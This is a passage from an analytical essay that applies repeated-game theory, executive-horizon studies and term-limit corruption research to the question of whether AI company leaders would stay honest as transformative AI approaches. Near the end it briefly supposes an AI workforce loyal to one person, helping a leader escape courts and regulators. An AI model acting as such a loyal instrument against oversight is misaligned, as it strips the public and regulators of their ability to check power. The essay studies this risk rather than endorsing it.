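We can turn a forecast into a value of h by assuming that the relationship has the same chance of ending in each year it lasts. If the median forecast is ten years, the relationship has an even chance of lasting that long, so (1−h)¹⁰ = 0.5 and h is about 6.7 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, δ is 0.933/1.05, or about 0.89. The table applies this calculation to the leader who can earn 3 a year by staying honest or 10 once by a breach, and who stays honest only if δ is at least 0.7.

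| Median time to the end | Yearly end probability h | Discount factor δ | Value of honest dealing | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end expected | 0 | 0.95 | 63 | Honesty |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 0.92 | 37 | Honesty |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.89 | 27 | Honesty |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 0.83 | 18 | Honesty |
| 3 years | 20.6% | 0.76 | 12 | Honesty |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 0.67 | 9 | Breach |
| 1 year | 50% | 0.48 | 6 | Breach |

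A breach becomes the leader's better choice when the median forecast falls below about two and a quarter years. Cutting the forecast from ten years to five removes a third of the value of honest dealing, but honesty remains the better choice. If a breach brought 20 instead of 10, honesty would require a δ of at least 0.85, and the threshold would rise to a median of about six years.

In the table, transformative AI is assumed to end the relationship. If the chance of that were only one half, a two-year median for the technology would imply a yearly end probability of about 15 percent, and δ would be at least 0.81, which is high enough that honesty would still be in the leader's interest. A leader who expects courts and investors to survive the transition therefore has much more reason to protect a good reputation than one who doesn't, even if both expect the technology in the same year.

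### When an uncertain end still causes unraveling

If h is constant, the leader faces the same decision every year, so the best choice never changes. Few people expect h to be constant for AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in about five years usually thinks it is unlikely next year and more likely later, so h rises over time for that person.

Suppose h is 5 percent this year, rises by five percentage points a year until it reaches 30 percent in year six, and then stays there. The median end date falls in the fifth year. In year six, δ is 0.67 and the leader would breach, so the partner refuses to deal. In year five, δ is 0.71, but there are no later dealings to protect, so the leader compares 3 with 10 and would breach. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, including the first, when the chance of an end is only 5 percent. With a constant h and a median of five years, honest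 dealing would have been stable throughout.

Benoît and Krishna give an example of this in a prisoner's dilemma with no final round. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls toward one half without ever reaching it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5. Cooperation then requires the chance of another round to stay at or above 0.6. It eventually drops below that, however slowly it falls, so the players never cooperate, even in the early rounds. If a lone defector gets 4 instead, the threshold is 0.5, which the chance always exceeds, so cooperation becomes possible. Both games could go on forever, so an unlimited horizon does not guarantee that cooperation is possible.

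A known latest date also restores backward induction, even if the actual end is uncertain. *Modeling finitely-repeated games with uncertain termination* (Basu, 1987) was an early treatment of games that must stop at some unknown point. Suppose a company and its regulator both know that there will be at most ten more permits, and that any of them might be the last. The tenth permit is then the known last round, and the induction runs back from it to the first. *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987) likewise found that prisoner's dilemmas of finite but indefinite length lack the cooperative equilibria of endless ones.

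In theory, if both sides were certain that transformative AI would exist by 2035, this could therefore weaken reputational incentives more than a forecast of earlier arrival with no upper limit. But both would have to be completely certain, and most people would leave some chance that the technology takes longer than any date they could name.

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied what happens when the chance of another round approaches zero. If players can only cooperate or defect, as in the permit game, cooperation is impossible from the start. If they can choose among many degrees of cooperation, some of it can survive if the chance doesn't fall too fast. A chance that halves every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16) falls slowly enough, but one that is squared every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256) does not.

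Cooperation by degrees helps because a player can offer slightly more than best serves its immediate interest. The player loses almost nothing and the other side benefits noticeably, so even a small chance of another round makes the offer worthwhile. A company can disclose somewhat more or less about its safety tests, so this kind of cooperation might continue as the end approaches. A leader can't make a decisive move by degrees, so the result offers little protection against one.

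### Ends that only one side knows about

The leader of an AI company sees the company's unreleased models and may know before anyone else that the final period is near. A regulator may know of plans that the leader hasn't heard about. Samuelson (1987) found in *A note on uncertainty and cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* that private information about the number of rounds can make cooperation possible.

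Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, showed how little uncertainty about a game's length is needed to make cooperation possible. In his version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players always know the length to within a fixed number of rounds, and almost always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on, for a number of levels that grows with the length of the game. The length is still not common knowledge, which would require infinitely many levels. In a long enough game, this gap is enough to sustain cooperation, along with nearly every other outcome that the folk theorem allows.

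The result is less reassuring for an AI company, which may face only a handful of important decisions before transformative AI arrives. Neyman's departure from common knowledge can be exponentially small only because the game is long. In a shorter game, the parties would need to be more uncertain about when it ends. They probably are, since nobody knows the date of transformative AI to within a year or two.

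Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, gives a more concrete model, in which two partners decide in each round whether to work or shirk. Each privately knows their own last round, and the game ends when the first of them leaves. If working lowers a partner's own payoff by 7 and raises the other's by 10, each gets 3 when both work, and a partner who shirks while the other works gets 10, as in the earlier example.

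A partner who is about to leave shirks in the final round but still has a reason to work in the round before it. The other partner probably expects to stay longer and will therefore work in the final round, but only if both work in the round before. A partner who works in that earlier round gives up 7 and gains 10 in the final round if the other is still willing to work, so working is worthwhile if the chance that the other is willing is at least 0.7. When the two departure dates are unrelated, this condition holds as long as each partner has no more than about a 16 percent chance of leaving in any round. The partners then cooperate in every round except the last.

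This simple arrangement fails if the partners are too likely to leave at the same time, which in this example means a chance above 3/17, or about 18 percent. Transformative AI would probably end many relationships at once, so the chance for a leader and a regulator could easily exceed that figure. Salmi proves that cooperation is still possible whenever the chance is below 100 percent, as long as the partners expect enough rounds. They work for most of the game and then begin to shirk at random as the end approaches.

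#### How early the cheating starts

In one variant of Salmi's model, a single event, such as their employer's bankruptcy, ends the game for both partners. Each partner has the same chance of learning the date in advance and doesn't know whether the other has learned it. Partners who haven't learned the date keep working. Those who have learned it become unpredictable near the end. Each further round of cooperation makes it more likely that the other partner doesn't know the date.

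Suppose each partner has a 90 percent chance of learning the date of the last round. Only a partner who doesn't know the date will work in that round. In an earlier round, an informed partner will work only if there is at least a 70 percent chance that the other will work in both that round and the next. The chance that the other partner has never shirked can therefore fall to 70 percent of its previous value every two rounds. Six of these steps bring it from 100 percent to about 12 percent, and a seventh would take it below the 10 percent chance that the partner doesn't know the date. Shirking can therefore begin 12 rounds before the last.

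| Chance that the other partner also knows the date | Rounds before the last in which cheating can begin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 38 |

How this applies to an AI company depends on how often the parties deal with each other. If they exchange information every month, 12 rounds take one year. If they meet once a year to settle a permit, 12 rounds take longer than many people expect to wait for transformative AI, so a leader who knew the date might cheat at once.

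Another of Salmi's variants is closer to an AI leader's position. Only one partner will leave, and that partner knows when. The other may or may not have found out. Cooperation can again continue until near the end, because a partner who has found out acts so that the one leaving thinks the secret is still safe. A regulator who has learned that a company is close to a decisive system could likewise have reason to keep treating the company normally for a while.

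Salmi says her result would probably fail if the partners' departure dates became more closely linked over time, or if each learned the other's date by waiting. The period of unreliable conduct would then grow, and cooperation would end early. This could happen with AI if leaks and published test results gradually give everyone the same view of how close the technology is. Her partners also gain nothing from leaving, and the last betrayal, unlike a decisive move, is no larger than any other.

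### Ends that people bring about themselves

Transformative AI will arrive because companies build it, so their leaders can influence when dealings end. The discussion so far has treated that timing as outside their control. A leader whose breach makes a disaster more likely also bears part of the risk.

Suppose a leader earns 3 a year by holding back and 10 a year by racing ahead, and no partner can punish the racing. Racing also raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would end all of the leader's earnings. At an interest rate of 5 percent, holding back has a present value of 63 if there is no other danger. If racing adds more than about 12 percentage points to the yearly risk, it is worth less than 63, and a purely selfish leader would hold back.

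If other companies create a 20 percent yearly risk of the same disaster whatever this leader does, holding back is worth only 12.6, and racing is better unless it adds more than 58 percentage points of risk. A leader who expects the disaster anyway has much less reason to avoid hastening it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies risk a shared disaster if AI outruns safety research. The model shows how great this danger must be to sustain restraint, or "pacing", in which the companies advance only as fast as safety research does. The table uses values from one of their numerical illustrations, in which a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. It also assumes that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety research the companies are.

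| Speed of safety research, as a share of the fastest AI progress | Only racing is stable if the disaster rate is | Either can be stable | Only pacing is stable if the disaster rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 90% | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

The disaster rate is the expected number of disasters per unit of time if the danger continued, so it can exceed 1. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a company gains less by racing ahead of that research. But in another version of the model, where risk grows steadily as AI progress gets further ahead of safety research, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as the fastest AI progress. If each company expects the other to race, a company that slows down alone may only give up its lead.

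Hidden progress matters most when the danger is moderate, because pacing is then stable only if rivals see each other's advances soon enough. If they see them six months late, and safety research runs at half of full speed, a company can secretly gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Pacing can survive any delay if the danger is high enough, but fails however short the delay if the danger is very low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

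This can be reconciled with Salmi's advice that organizations should tell people about coming changes privately, not publicly, because the two results concern different information. In Salmi's setting, partners see every breach immediately, and keeping the end secret helps them by preventing backward induction. Fudenberg and Koh's companies hide the breach itself, which delays the punishment. AI companies would find it hard to keep only one of these secrets, because an unreleased model can be evidence both that the end is near and that its owner has broken a promise to slow down.

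#### A race to an unknown finish

The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model harms both companies. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead models a race that one side can win. Two states accumulate discoveries until one of them reaches transformative AI. After that, neither state can act, and in every later period the winner benefits and the loser is harmed. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will be the last, but each new advance by the leading state has the same chance of ending the race.

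In one of their examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery by the leading state has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. If only the leading state does research, the end probability is therefore 4 percent per period. It is constant, as in the first table, but would fall to zero if research stopped.

The two states can sometimes avoid a race by making a deal. The state that is behind stops its research, and each time the leading state makes a new discovery, it shares an older one. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. Both know from the start that the leading state will not share its final discovery, but the deal can still hold because neither can tell beforehand which discovery will be the final one.

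Paying a rival state not to compete works less well than sharing discoveries with it. Once the leading state is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer threaten to catch up, and the payments stop. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal at the start, so the agreement unravels even without a fixed end date. Sharing discoveries keeps the rival close enough to resume the race, so the leading state still has a reason to honour the deal.

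Even then, cooperation depends on the size of the lead. In an example with high stakes, both states would cooperate if the leading state was two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, its rival would prefer to race, and with a lead of three or more, the leading state would. This suggests that partners of an AI company have reason to watch how much they can still retaliate, as well as how close the technology is. A leader who is far enough ahead may stop cooperating well before the final discovery.

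### How people behave when the end is random

Experimenters can imitate an uncertain end by letting chance decide after each round whether a match continues. Dal Bó found that people cooperated more when another round was more likely. They also cooperated more in these matches than in matches of fixed length, even when the expected number of rounds was the same. However, Normann and Wallace (2012), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment*, found no significant difference in average cooperation between known, unknown and random ends, although the type of ending could affect what people did late in the game.

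These players faced other people, so they may have defected because they feared that their partners were about to. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this fear by pairing each player with a computer. Players knew that the computer would cooperate until they defected and then defect for good. They earned 75 points for each round of mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting while the computer cooperated, and 30 for each round of mutual defection. To earn the most points, a player should have cooperated throughout if the chance of another round was above 0.5, and defected throughout if it was lower.

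Duffy and colleagues tested two groups of students and a group of online workers, and all three groups responded strongly to the chance of another round.

| Group | First-round cooperation at the lowest chance (0.1) | First-round cooperation at the highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Students, mostly short matches | 10% | 76% (chance of 0.7) |
| Online workers, mostly short matches | 26% | 74% (chance of 0.7) |
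| Students, mostly long matches | 15% | 78% (chance of 0.85) |

But only 1 to 3 percent of people made the best choice in every round of every match. Many cooperated at first and defected later, although the chance of another round had not changed. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and interpret it as an attempt to guess the last round and defect in it. It became more common with experience, and may have been more common among people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. So it may not be a simple mistake that practised or clever people avoid.

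End-timing makes a constant h less reassuring than it seemed. The experiment suggests that even if h stayed the same, some people would pick a moment when they felt the end was due. The leader of an AI company would have more than a feeling to go on, because news of each new model gives some indication of how much time is left.

A computer can't suffer from a betrayal, so some people who tried to outguess one might refuse to betray investors or the public. These players also risked only a few later rounds of cooperation if they guessed wrong, while a leader who attempted a decisive move too early could face prison.

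### What disagreement about timelines does

Leaders of frontier AI companies have said that AI matching human intelligence is years away, while other forecasters expect it to take decades. Disagreement this wide makes it very unlikely that a particular end date is common knowledge, and so protects against unraveling in which both sides reason backward from the same last round.

A leader's concern for reputation doesn't protect a partner who expects the end later than the leader does. Suppose the leader privately expects it in about two years and a regulator expects it in about ten. The leader's δ is 0.67, so a breach pays. The regulator assumes the leader's δ is 0.89 and sees no reason to worry. If their views are reversed, the regulator may refuse to deal with a leader who would have been honest for years. Partners therefore need to know what the leader believes about timelines, but a leader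 who plans a breach has a reason to claim to expect the end later than he or she does.

A leader's own uncertainty about timelines can make restraint more stable. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that progress is fast, with a two-year median, or slow, with a twenty-year median. The chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year is then about 16 percent. If five years pass without it, the slow case looks much more likely, and the yearly chance falls to about 8 percent. Future dealings therefore become more valuable with each uneventful year, whereas they lose value as a deadline that everyone expects gets closer. A rapid series of breakthroughs would raise the estimated yearly chance.

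#### A contract with a declared endpoint

Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI had an uncertain endpoint. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that came before AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system. Microsoft was therefore investing in a partnership whose main benefit OpenAI could end by declaring AGI. OpenAI might have had a reason to declare it early if it stood to gain more from ending the licence than it would lose in later support from Microsoft.

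In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced revised terms. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Some terms, such as revenue sharing, still depended on the panel's verdict.

The panel took control of the date away from one party, and the longer licence meant that a declaration would no longer end most of what Microsoft received. A public verdict would also turn a private belief about the end into common knowledge, which in theory makes late cooperation harder. Both companies know the fixed end date of 2032 in advance, but it poses less of a problem than the last permit did, because courts can enforce the contract until then and the companies can negotiate another one if each still needs something from the other.

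## Executives near departure and politicians in their last term

Many leaders know roughly when their time in charge will end, although nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Chief executives often retire around 65, and term limits stop some politicians from running again. Unlike most student subjects in laboratory experiments, these people have real power and long experience. Researchers can also compare them with similar leaders who expect to stay.

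The horizon problem is the tendency of executives near departure to neglect results that come after they leave. Suppose a research project lowers a company's profit by 10 this year and raises it by 4 in each of the next five years, for a net gain of 10. A chief executive who receives 1 percent of each year's profit and retires at the end of next year would lose 0.06 by approving the project. The executive would gain only by staying at least three years after this one.

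Ordinary short-termism can look like a horizon problem, but it affects executives throughout their careers, so only a change as departure approaches is evidence of one. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, a theoretical study of executive pay, cites a 2005 survey in which 78 percent of US executives were willing to sacrifice long-term value to beat market expectations. Declining ability could also explain a change near departure. *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (2011) describes chief executives who become "stale in the saddle" and lose touch with new opportunities and threats. Executives in decline would probably make worse decisions of every kind, whereas those with a short horizon would mainly neglect long-term results.

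### Research spending before retirement

Executives who are about to leave may underinvest in research, because it lowers profit now and may not pay off for years. The best-known study, Dechow and Sloan's *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (1991), found that chief executives tend to cut research and development spending at the end of their tenure.

Other studies disagree. Butler and Newman (1989) compared companies whose chief executives were in their final year with a matched sample and found no such cuts. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) attributed the cuts mainly to poor company performance, which can lead to both lower spending and a change of leader. Cazier (2011) also found no cuts before retirement. According to Lammertink's master's thesis, *The CEO career horizon problem* (2022), Cazier suggested that earlier findings came from comparing different companies. For example, if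 older executives tend to run companies that spend less on research, such a comparison would show a gap even if nobody changed their spending.

In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, the economists Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. They had good reasons to expect cuts, because executives typically had little time left in the job compared with how long many investments take to pay off, and bonuses based on current earnings were an important part of their pay.

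The results may be mixed partly because boards can see research spending and respond to it. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* raises this objection to the usual account of selfish cuts, citing evidence from Cheng (2004) that pay committees deter such cuts by adjusting executives' contracts near retirement. A finding of no cut may therefore reflect the board's oversight rather than what the executive would do without it. An AI company leader who planned a decisive move would have strong reason to keep it out of the accounts, where the board could see it.

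### What executives can still gain or lose

Economists use the term career concerns for a worker's concern about how present performance affects future pay. Employers judge ability from current results, and competition between employers raises or lowers the worker's pay to match. Ignoring discounting, a good result that raises pay by $1 a year is worth $10 to someone with ten more years of work, but only $1 to someone with one more year. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, concluded that the best contract makes up for this loss of motivation by tying pay most closely to performance near retirement. Data on chief executives' pay supported the prediction.

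The way companies pay executives is indirect evidence that career concerns fade, because it doesn't show how executives would behave without those pay arrangements. Career concerns also reward executives for appearing capable, which is different from being honest. An executive who hides a failed safety test may look more capable to employers than one who reports it.

Retirement may not be the final period for a chief executive's reputational incentives. Brickley, Coles and Linck (1998), in *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire?*, studied 277 retired chief executives and found that those who had performed well were much more likely to sit on their own company's board two years later, or on other companies' boards. According to a press release on Newswise, annual stock returns in the executives' final years were 10.7 percent higher at companies whose chief executives stayed on the board than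 at companies whose chief executives did not.

These seats could give executives a reason to keep working hard until they leave, but the correlation doesn't prove that they do. Boards may prefer able people, who would have performed well anyway. *What's happened over the past 10 years*, a follow-up to that study, compared executives who retired in 1989–1993 with those who retired in 1998–2002. Accounting performance helped to explain the number of outside seats only in the earlier group, while the link between stock performance and a seat on the executive's own board was stronger in the later group.

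Takeovers show a clearer change near a chief executive's retirement. A takeover often ends the career of the target company's chief executive, which matters less to someone who was about to retire. In *CEO preferences and acquisitions*, Jenter and Lewellen (2015) used closeness to age 65 to measure how much a chief executive would personally lose. Their data, according to NBER's summary, covered 5,537 public US companies from 1992 to 2008. A company had close to a 4 percent chance a year of receiving a bid before its chief executive reached 65, and the chance rose sharply at that age.

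Whether shareholders suffered is less clear. Jenter and Lewellen's 2011 working paper reported lower takeover premiums when the chief executive was over 65, but the published version found similar premiums for older and younger executives. Younger executives may have been blocking good offers to keep their jobs, in which case approaching retirement removed a conflict of interest. The study is good evidence that executives respond to what they personally have left to lose, but it doesn't show that they become less honest near retirement.

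### Politicians who cannot run again

When the law sets a politician's last term, the date of departure does not depend on poor performance or a private wish to leave, which removes one of the problems with studying executives. But many politicians in their last term have already won re-election, so they often differ from other politicians. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore mixes the effect of lost accountability (voters can no longer reward or punish last-term politicians) with the effect of selection (voters have already removed some of the worst).

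*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared US governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. It found that taxes and spending responded to a binding term limit when the governor was a Democrat, producing a fiscal cycle that lowered state income in the years when the limit applied. However, when Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s in a 2003 paper, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared.

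*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) explained the disappearance by separating one-term limits from two-term limits. Its main sample was 14 states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, with data from 1950 to 2000. A first-term governor can run again under a two-term limit but not under a one-term limit. Neither has won re-election yet, so a difference between them reflects accountability. Governors in their second and last term can't run again either, but they have won re-election and gained experience. Comparing them with one-term governors therefore isolates what Alt and colleagues call competence.

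| Governor | Can run again | Has won re-election | State spending per person | State taxes per person | Yearly economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term, one-term limit | No | No | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| First term, two-term limit | Yes | No | 4.8% lower | 3.9% lower | 0.66 points higher |
| Second term, two-term limit | No | Yes | 4.1% lower | 3.0% lower | 0.45 points higher (not statistically significant) |

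Under a two-term limit, voters can no longer hold governors accountable through reelection in the second term, but by then they have replaced some of the weaker ones. These two effects are about the same size, so the average governor performs about as well in the second term as in the first. As more states adopted two-term limits, the average difference between governors who could run again and those who couldn't shrank, although the loss of accountability remained.

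Alt and colleagues controlled for each governor's earlier political experience, in case longer limits attracted better candidates. They also repeated the analysis without the governors who were in office when the rules changed, and the results held. The evidence was weaker in a separate comparison with states that had no term limits. Taxes and borrowing costs were higher under second-term governors who couldn't run again, but differences in spending and growth were not statistically significant.

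Low taxes and spending are a rough measure of good conduct, since some voters want more public services. Competence is also a poor substitute for accountability if the concern is that a leader will make a decisive move. A leader who has survived years of scrutiny from investors and regulators is probably more capable than average, which would make such a move more likely to succeed.

#### Corruption among Brazilian mayors

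Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, measured misconduct more directly. Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan read the reports on 496 municipalities and calculated the share of audited money involved in rigged contracts, theft or inflated prices.

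The share averaged 7.4 percent under second-term mayors and was 1.9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors. The gap was 2.7 points after Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences between municipalities and between mayors. They put the reduction at 27 percent and estimated that second-term mayors stole about $55,000 more on average.

Mayors can return to office after sitting out a term, but only 12 percent of these second-term mayors won the office again in 2008, so for most of them the second term was close to a real last period. Ferraz and Finan then tested other reasons why second-term mayors might be more corrupt.

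| Other possible explanation | First-term mayors used for comparison | How much lower their share of corrupt spending was |
|---|---|---|
| Re-elected mayors govern different kinds of places | Those who took office when an incumbent narrowly lost | 2.8 to 4.7 points |
| Re-elected mayors are more skilled politicians | Those who went on to win re-election | 4.0 points |
| Re-elected mayors have had longer to learn how to steal | Those who had been mayor before | 3.8 points |

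The estimates from close elections are imprecise, and the weaker ones are not clearly different from zero. The 4.0-point estimate is probably too high, because voters had seen some of the audits and removed corrupt mayors before the comparison. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to 3.4 points.

The pattern of misconduct is further evidence against the idea that mayors simply learn to steal. Ferraz and Finan counted violations that voters would rarely notice or care about, such as contracts with too few bidders where the work was still done. First-term and second-term mayors committed these at about the same rate. Mayors who wanted another term seem to have avoided only the misconduct that could lose them votes.

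Courts and journalists also made a large difference. In places with a judge, where prosecution is more likely, the gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors was small. The gap was 1.4 points in places with a local radio station or newspaper, but almost 10 points in places with neither. Second-term mayors were less corrupt in places with local media, while first-term mayors were slightly more corrupt. Ferraz and Finan's explanation is that a corrupt mayor gains little by imitating an honest one if journalists will expose the truth anyway, so such mayors steal at once and voters remove them sooner.

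Evidence from legislators is more mixed. In Alt and colleagues' review, some studies of the US Congress found that retiring members voted less often but not differently, while others found that they voted more in line with their own views. Voting this way need not be bad for the public. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a term limit makes re-election less valuable, so more politicians show their true preferences in their first term, and voters can then remove those they disagree with. This benefit depends on voters getting another vote, which they might not get after a decisive move.

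### Why companies outlast their leaders' last periods

Companies keep their customers' trust through many changes of leadership. If every retiring executive cheated and everyone foresaw it, backward induction would threaten that trust at any company whose leaders had known retirement dates. One explanation for why trust survives, from the economist Jacques Crémer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), is that members leave at different times.

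Suppose a firm always has three members. One joins and one retires each year, so each serves for three years. A member who works gives up 3 and produces 6, which all three share equally. The worker gets back only 2, so in a single year everyone would prefer to shirk, although each would gain 3 on balance if all of them worked.

Now suppose that members work in their first two years, and that if anyone shirks during those years, nobody works again. The member in the final year shirks and still gets 4 from the work of the other two. A member in the second year gets 4 − 3 = 1 by working and 4 the next year, for a total of 5. Shirking would bring 2 now and nothing later. A new member gets 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 by working and only 2 by shirking. The younger members therefore keep working, and the firm can go on forever, even though everybody knows when each member will leave and that each will shirk in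 the final year.

David Kreps, who helped develop the reputation models described earlier, offered another explanation in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). A good reputation can belong to the firm's name, which a departing owner can sell. For the leader who earns 3 from an honest year or 10 from a breach, with δ at 0.9, a new owner who keeps the partners' trust can expect honest dealing worth 30 from next year on, or 27 today. If the departing leader can sell the firm for 27, they have the same incentive to stay honest as someone who will never retire, because an honest last year brings 3 + 27 = 30, while a breach brings 10 and leaves nothing to sell.

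Most chief executives own only part of the company they run. If this leader owned a tenth of the firm, honesty would bring 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, less than the breach would bring. The leader would need to own at least 26 percent for honesty to be the better choice. Boards can increase what a departing leader has at stake, for example by deferring some of their pay.

A trusted name can also pass to a bad owner. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Steven Tadelis studied a market in which customers can't see when a firm changes hands. Names had value even when the market would last only a limited time, but there was no equilibrium in which only good owners bought good names. Similarly, an AI company known for caution could come under a less careful leader while the public still trusted its name.

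A valuable shared reputation also does not restrain a leader who no longer needs the organisation. In an earlier version of their study, Besley and Case found that the Democratic party appeared to lose votes after its governors' final terms, so the party had a reason to restrain them but evidently did not do enough. Parties are especially weak in Brazil. *The Incumbency Curse*, by Klasnja and Titiunik, analysed all mayoral elections there from 1996 to 2012 and found that a party that won the mayor's office suffered large losses at later elections. They attribute these losses to term limits combined with politicians' weak attachment to their parties.

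Some leaders care about the organisation itself. Silberzahn and Arrègle (2019), in *The career-horizon problem in capital investments for lone-founder and long-tenure acquirer CEOs*, studied large US companies outside finance from 1999 to 2010. They found that chief executives who had founded their company alone identified strongly with it, which could weaken the usual tendency to avoid large investments near retirement. This is encouraging for investors in founder-led AI companies but less so for everyone else, because a founder devoted to the company might make a decisive move on its behalf.

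### When the whole company reaches its last period

When an executive retires, successors, courts and people who will judge the executive's legacy are still there. Transformative AI might end the dealings that matter for everyone in the company at once. In Crémer's kind of firm, this is the one ending that staggered retirements can't protect against. If all three members know the year in which the firm will close, none of them works in that year, and cooperation unravels back to the start, as it did with the permits. A constant chance of closing does much less harm. With the same payoffs, the younger members would keep working even if the firm had a 60 percent chance of closing each year.

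At present, a 30-year-old engineer has decades of future work to protect and may refuse to help a 65-year-old leader deceive a regulator. If both believe that a decisive move is close and would put them beyond punishment, the engineer's longer future career is no longer much of a reason to refuse. Refusing may also no longer stop the leader. In Crémer's model, younger members protect the firm because it needs their work, but an AI workforce loyal to one person could do that work and would have no careers to protect.

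The market for names would fail for a similar reason. With the two-year median forecast from the earlier example, δ is 0.67, so a new owner would pay only about 6 for the firm's good name. The leader would earn about 9 in total from an honest last year, less than the 10 from a breach. Being able to sell the company corrects for the leader's own retirement, but not for the end of the dealings that made the company valuable.

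People within a company will probably disagree about how long customers, courts and governments will matter. Staff who expect them to matter for decades still have a reason to protect the company's reputation, even if its leader does not. They can act on that reason only if they learn of the leader's plans in time and the leader still depends on them.

The modest effects among governors and mayors are therefore a poor guide to how a leader would behave before a decisive move. Voters could no longer punish those politicians, but others, such as courts and journalists, usually still could. Even among second-term mayors, more than 90 percent of the audited money showed no sign of corruption. But the gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors was about seven times as large in places without local media as in places with it. None of these studies included anyone who expected to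 escape voters, courts and journalists at once.

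## Gambling for resurrection: risky bets by those about to lose

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bad bet because one is already likely to lose everything and would bear little of any further loss. Unlike a last-period effect, it can happen in the middle of a long relationship, because it requires only a position so poor that a further loss hardly matters. A leader with decades of work ahead may be in that position if their company is failing or someone is about to remove them, while a retiring executive may still have a great deal to lose.

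### A bet with the creditors' money

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 100. A safe course would leave it with assets worth 95, all of which would go to the creditors. A gamble with a 0.3 probability of success would leave the firm with 130 if it succeeded and 40 if it failed.

| Course | Value of the firm | Creditors get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Gamble that succeeds | 130 | 100 | 30 |
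| Gamble that fails | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 67 | 58 | 9 |

The gamble destroys 28 on average, but the owners prefer it because it is worth 9 to them and the safe course is worth nothing. The creditors bear the whole loss. If the owners had to cover unpaid debts themselves, they would choose the safe course, because it would cost them 5 and the gamble would cost 33 on average. They would also choose it if the firm owed less than 80, because they would then have enough of their own money at stake.

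The prospect of future dealings can make the gamble more or less attractive. If a rescued firm would bring its owners another 50 in later profits, the gamble is worth 0.3 × (30 + 50) = 24 to them instead of 9. Suppose instead that lenders would deal again with owners who had failed honestly, but not with owners whose gamble had failed, and that these future dealings are worth 20 to the owners. The safe course is then worth 20 and the gamble only 0.3 × (30 + 20) = 15. Reputation therefore restrains the owners of a failing firm if their reputation can survive the firm's failure.

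### Savings and loans: gambling or looting

The standard example is the American savings and loan industry, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes how many of these government-insured lenders became insolvent in the 1980s and the government paid for the losses. Insured depositors had little reason to withdraw from an insolvent lender, so its owners could keep betting with their money.

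The authorities were also slow to stop these lenders. According to Garcia, in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One*, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which insured the deposits, was bankrupt, and this kept it and the other regulators from taking the action the industry needed. It could not afford to close lenders whose owners had little left to lose and whose creditors didn't mind the risk.

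Heavy losses don't prove that the owners were gambling, however. Akerlof and Romer argued that some owners were looting instead. In the words of their abstract, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Bank Rescue Programs* (2009), looters "go broke for profit", whereas gamblers "go for broke". A gambler needs the firm to recover, but a looter takes money out of it and doesn't care whether it survives. If the owners in the example could pay themselves 20 before the firm failed, they would be certain to gain more than the 9 they could expect from the gamble.

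Akerlof and Romer point out that construction in Dallas continued even after the number of empty buildings had soared. Someone betting on rents would probably have stopped, but someone who made money from the loans and the building work didn't need tenants. Leonhardt's *The Looting of America's Coffers* (2009) similarly describes investors who borrowed huge sums, took large profits in good times and left the government with predictable losses.

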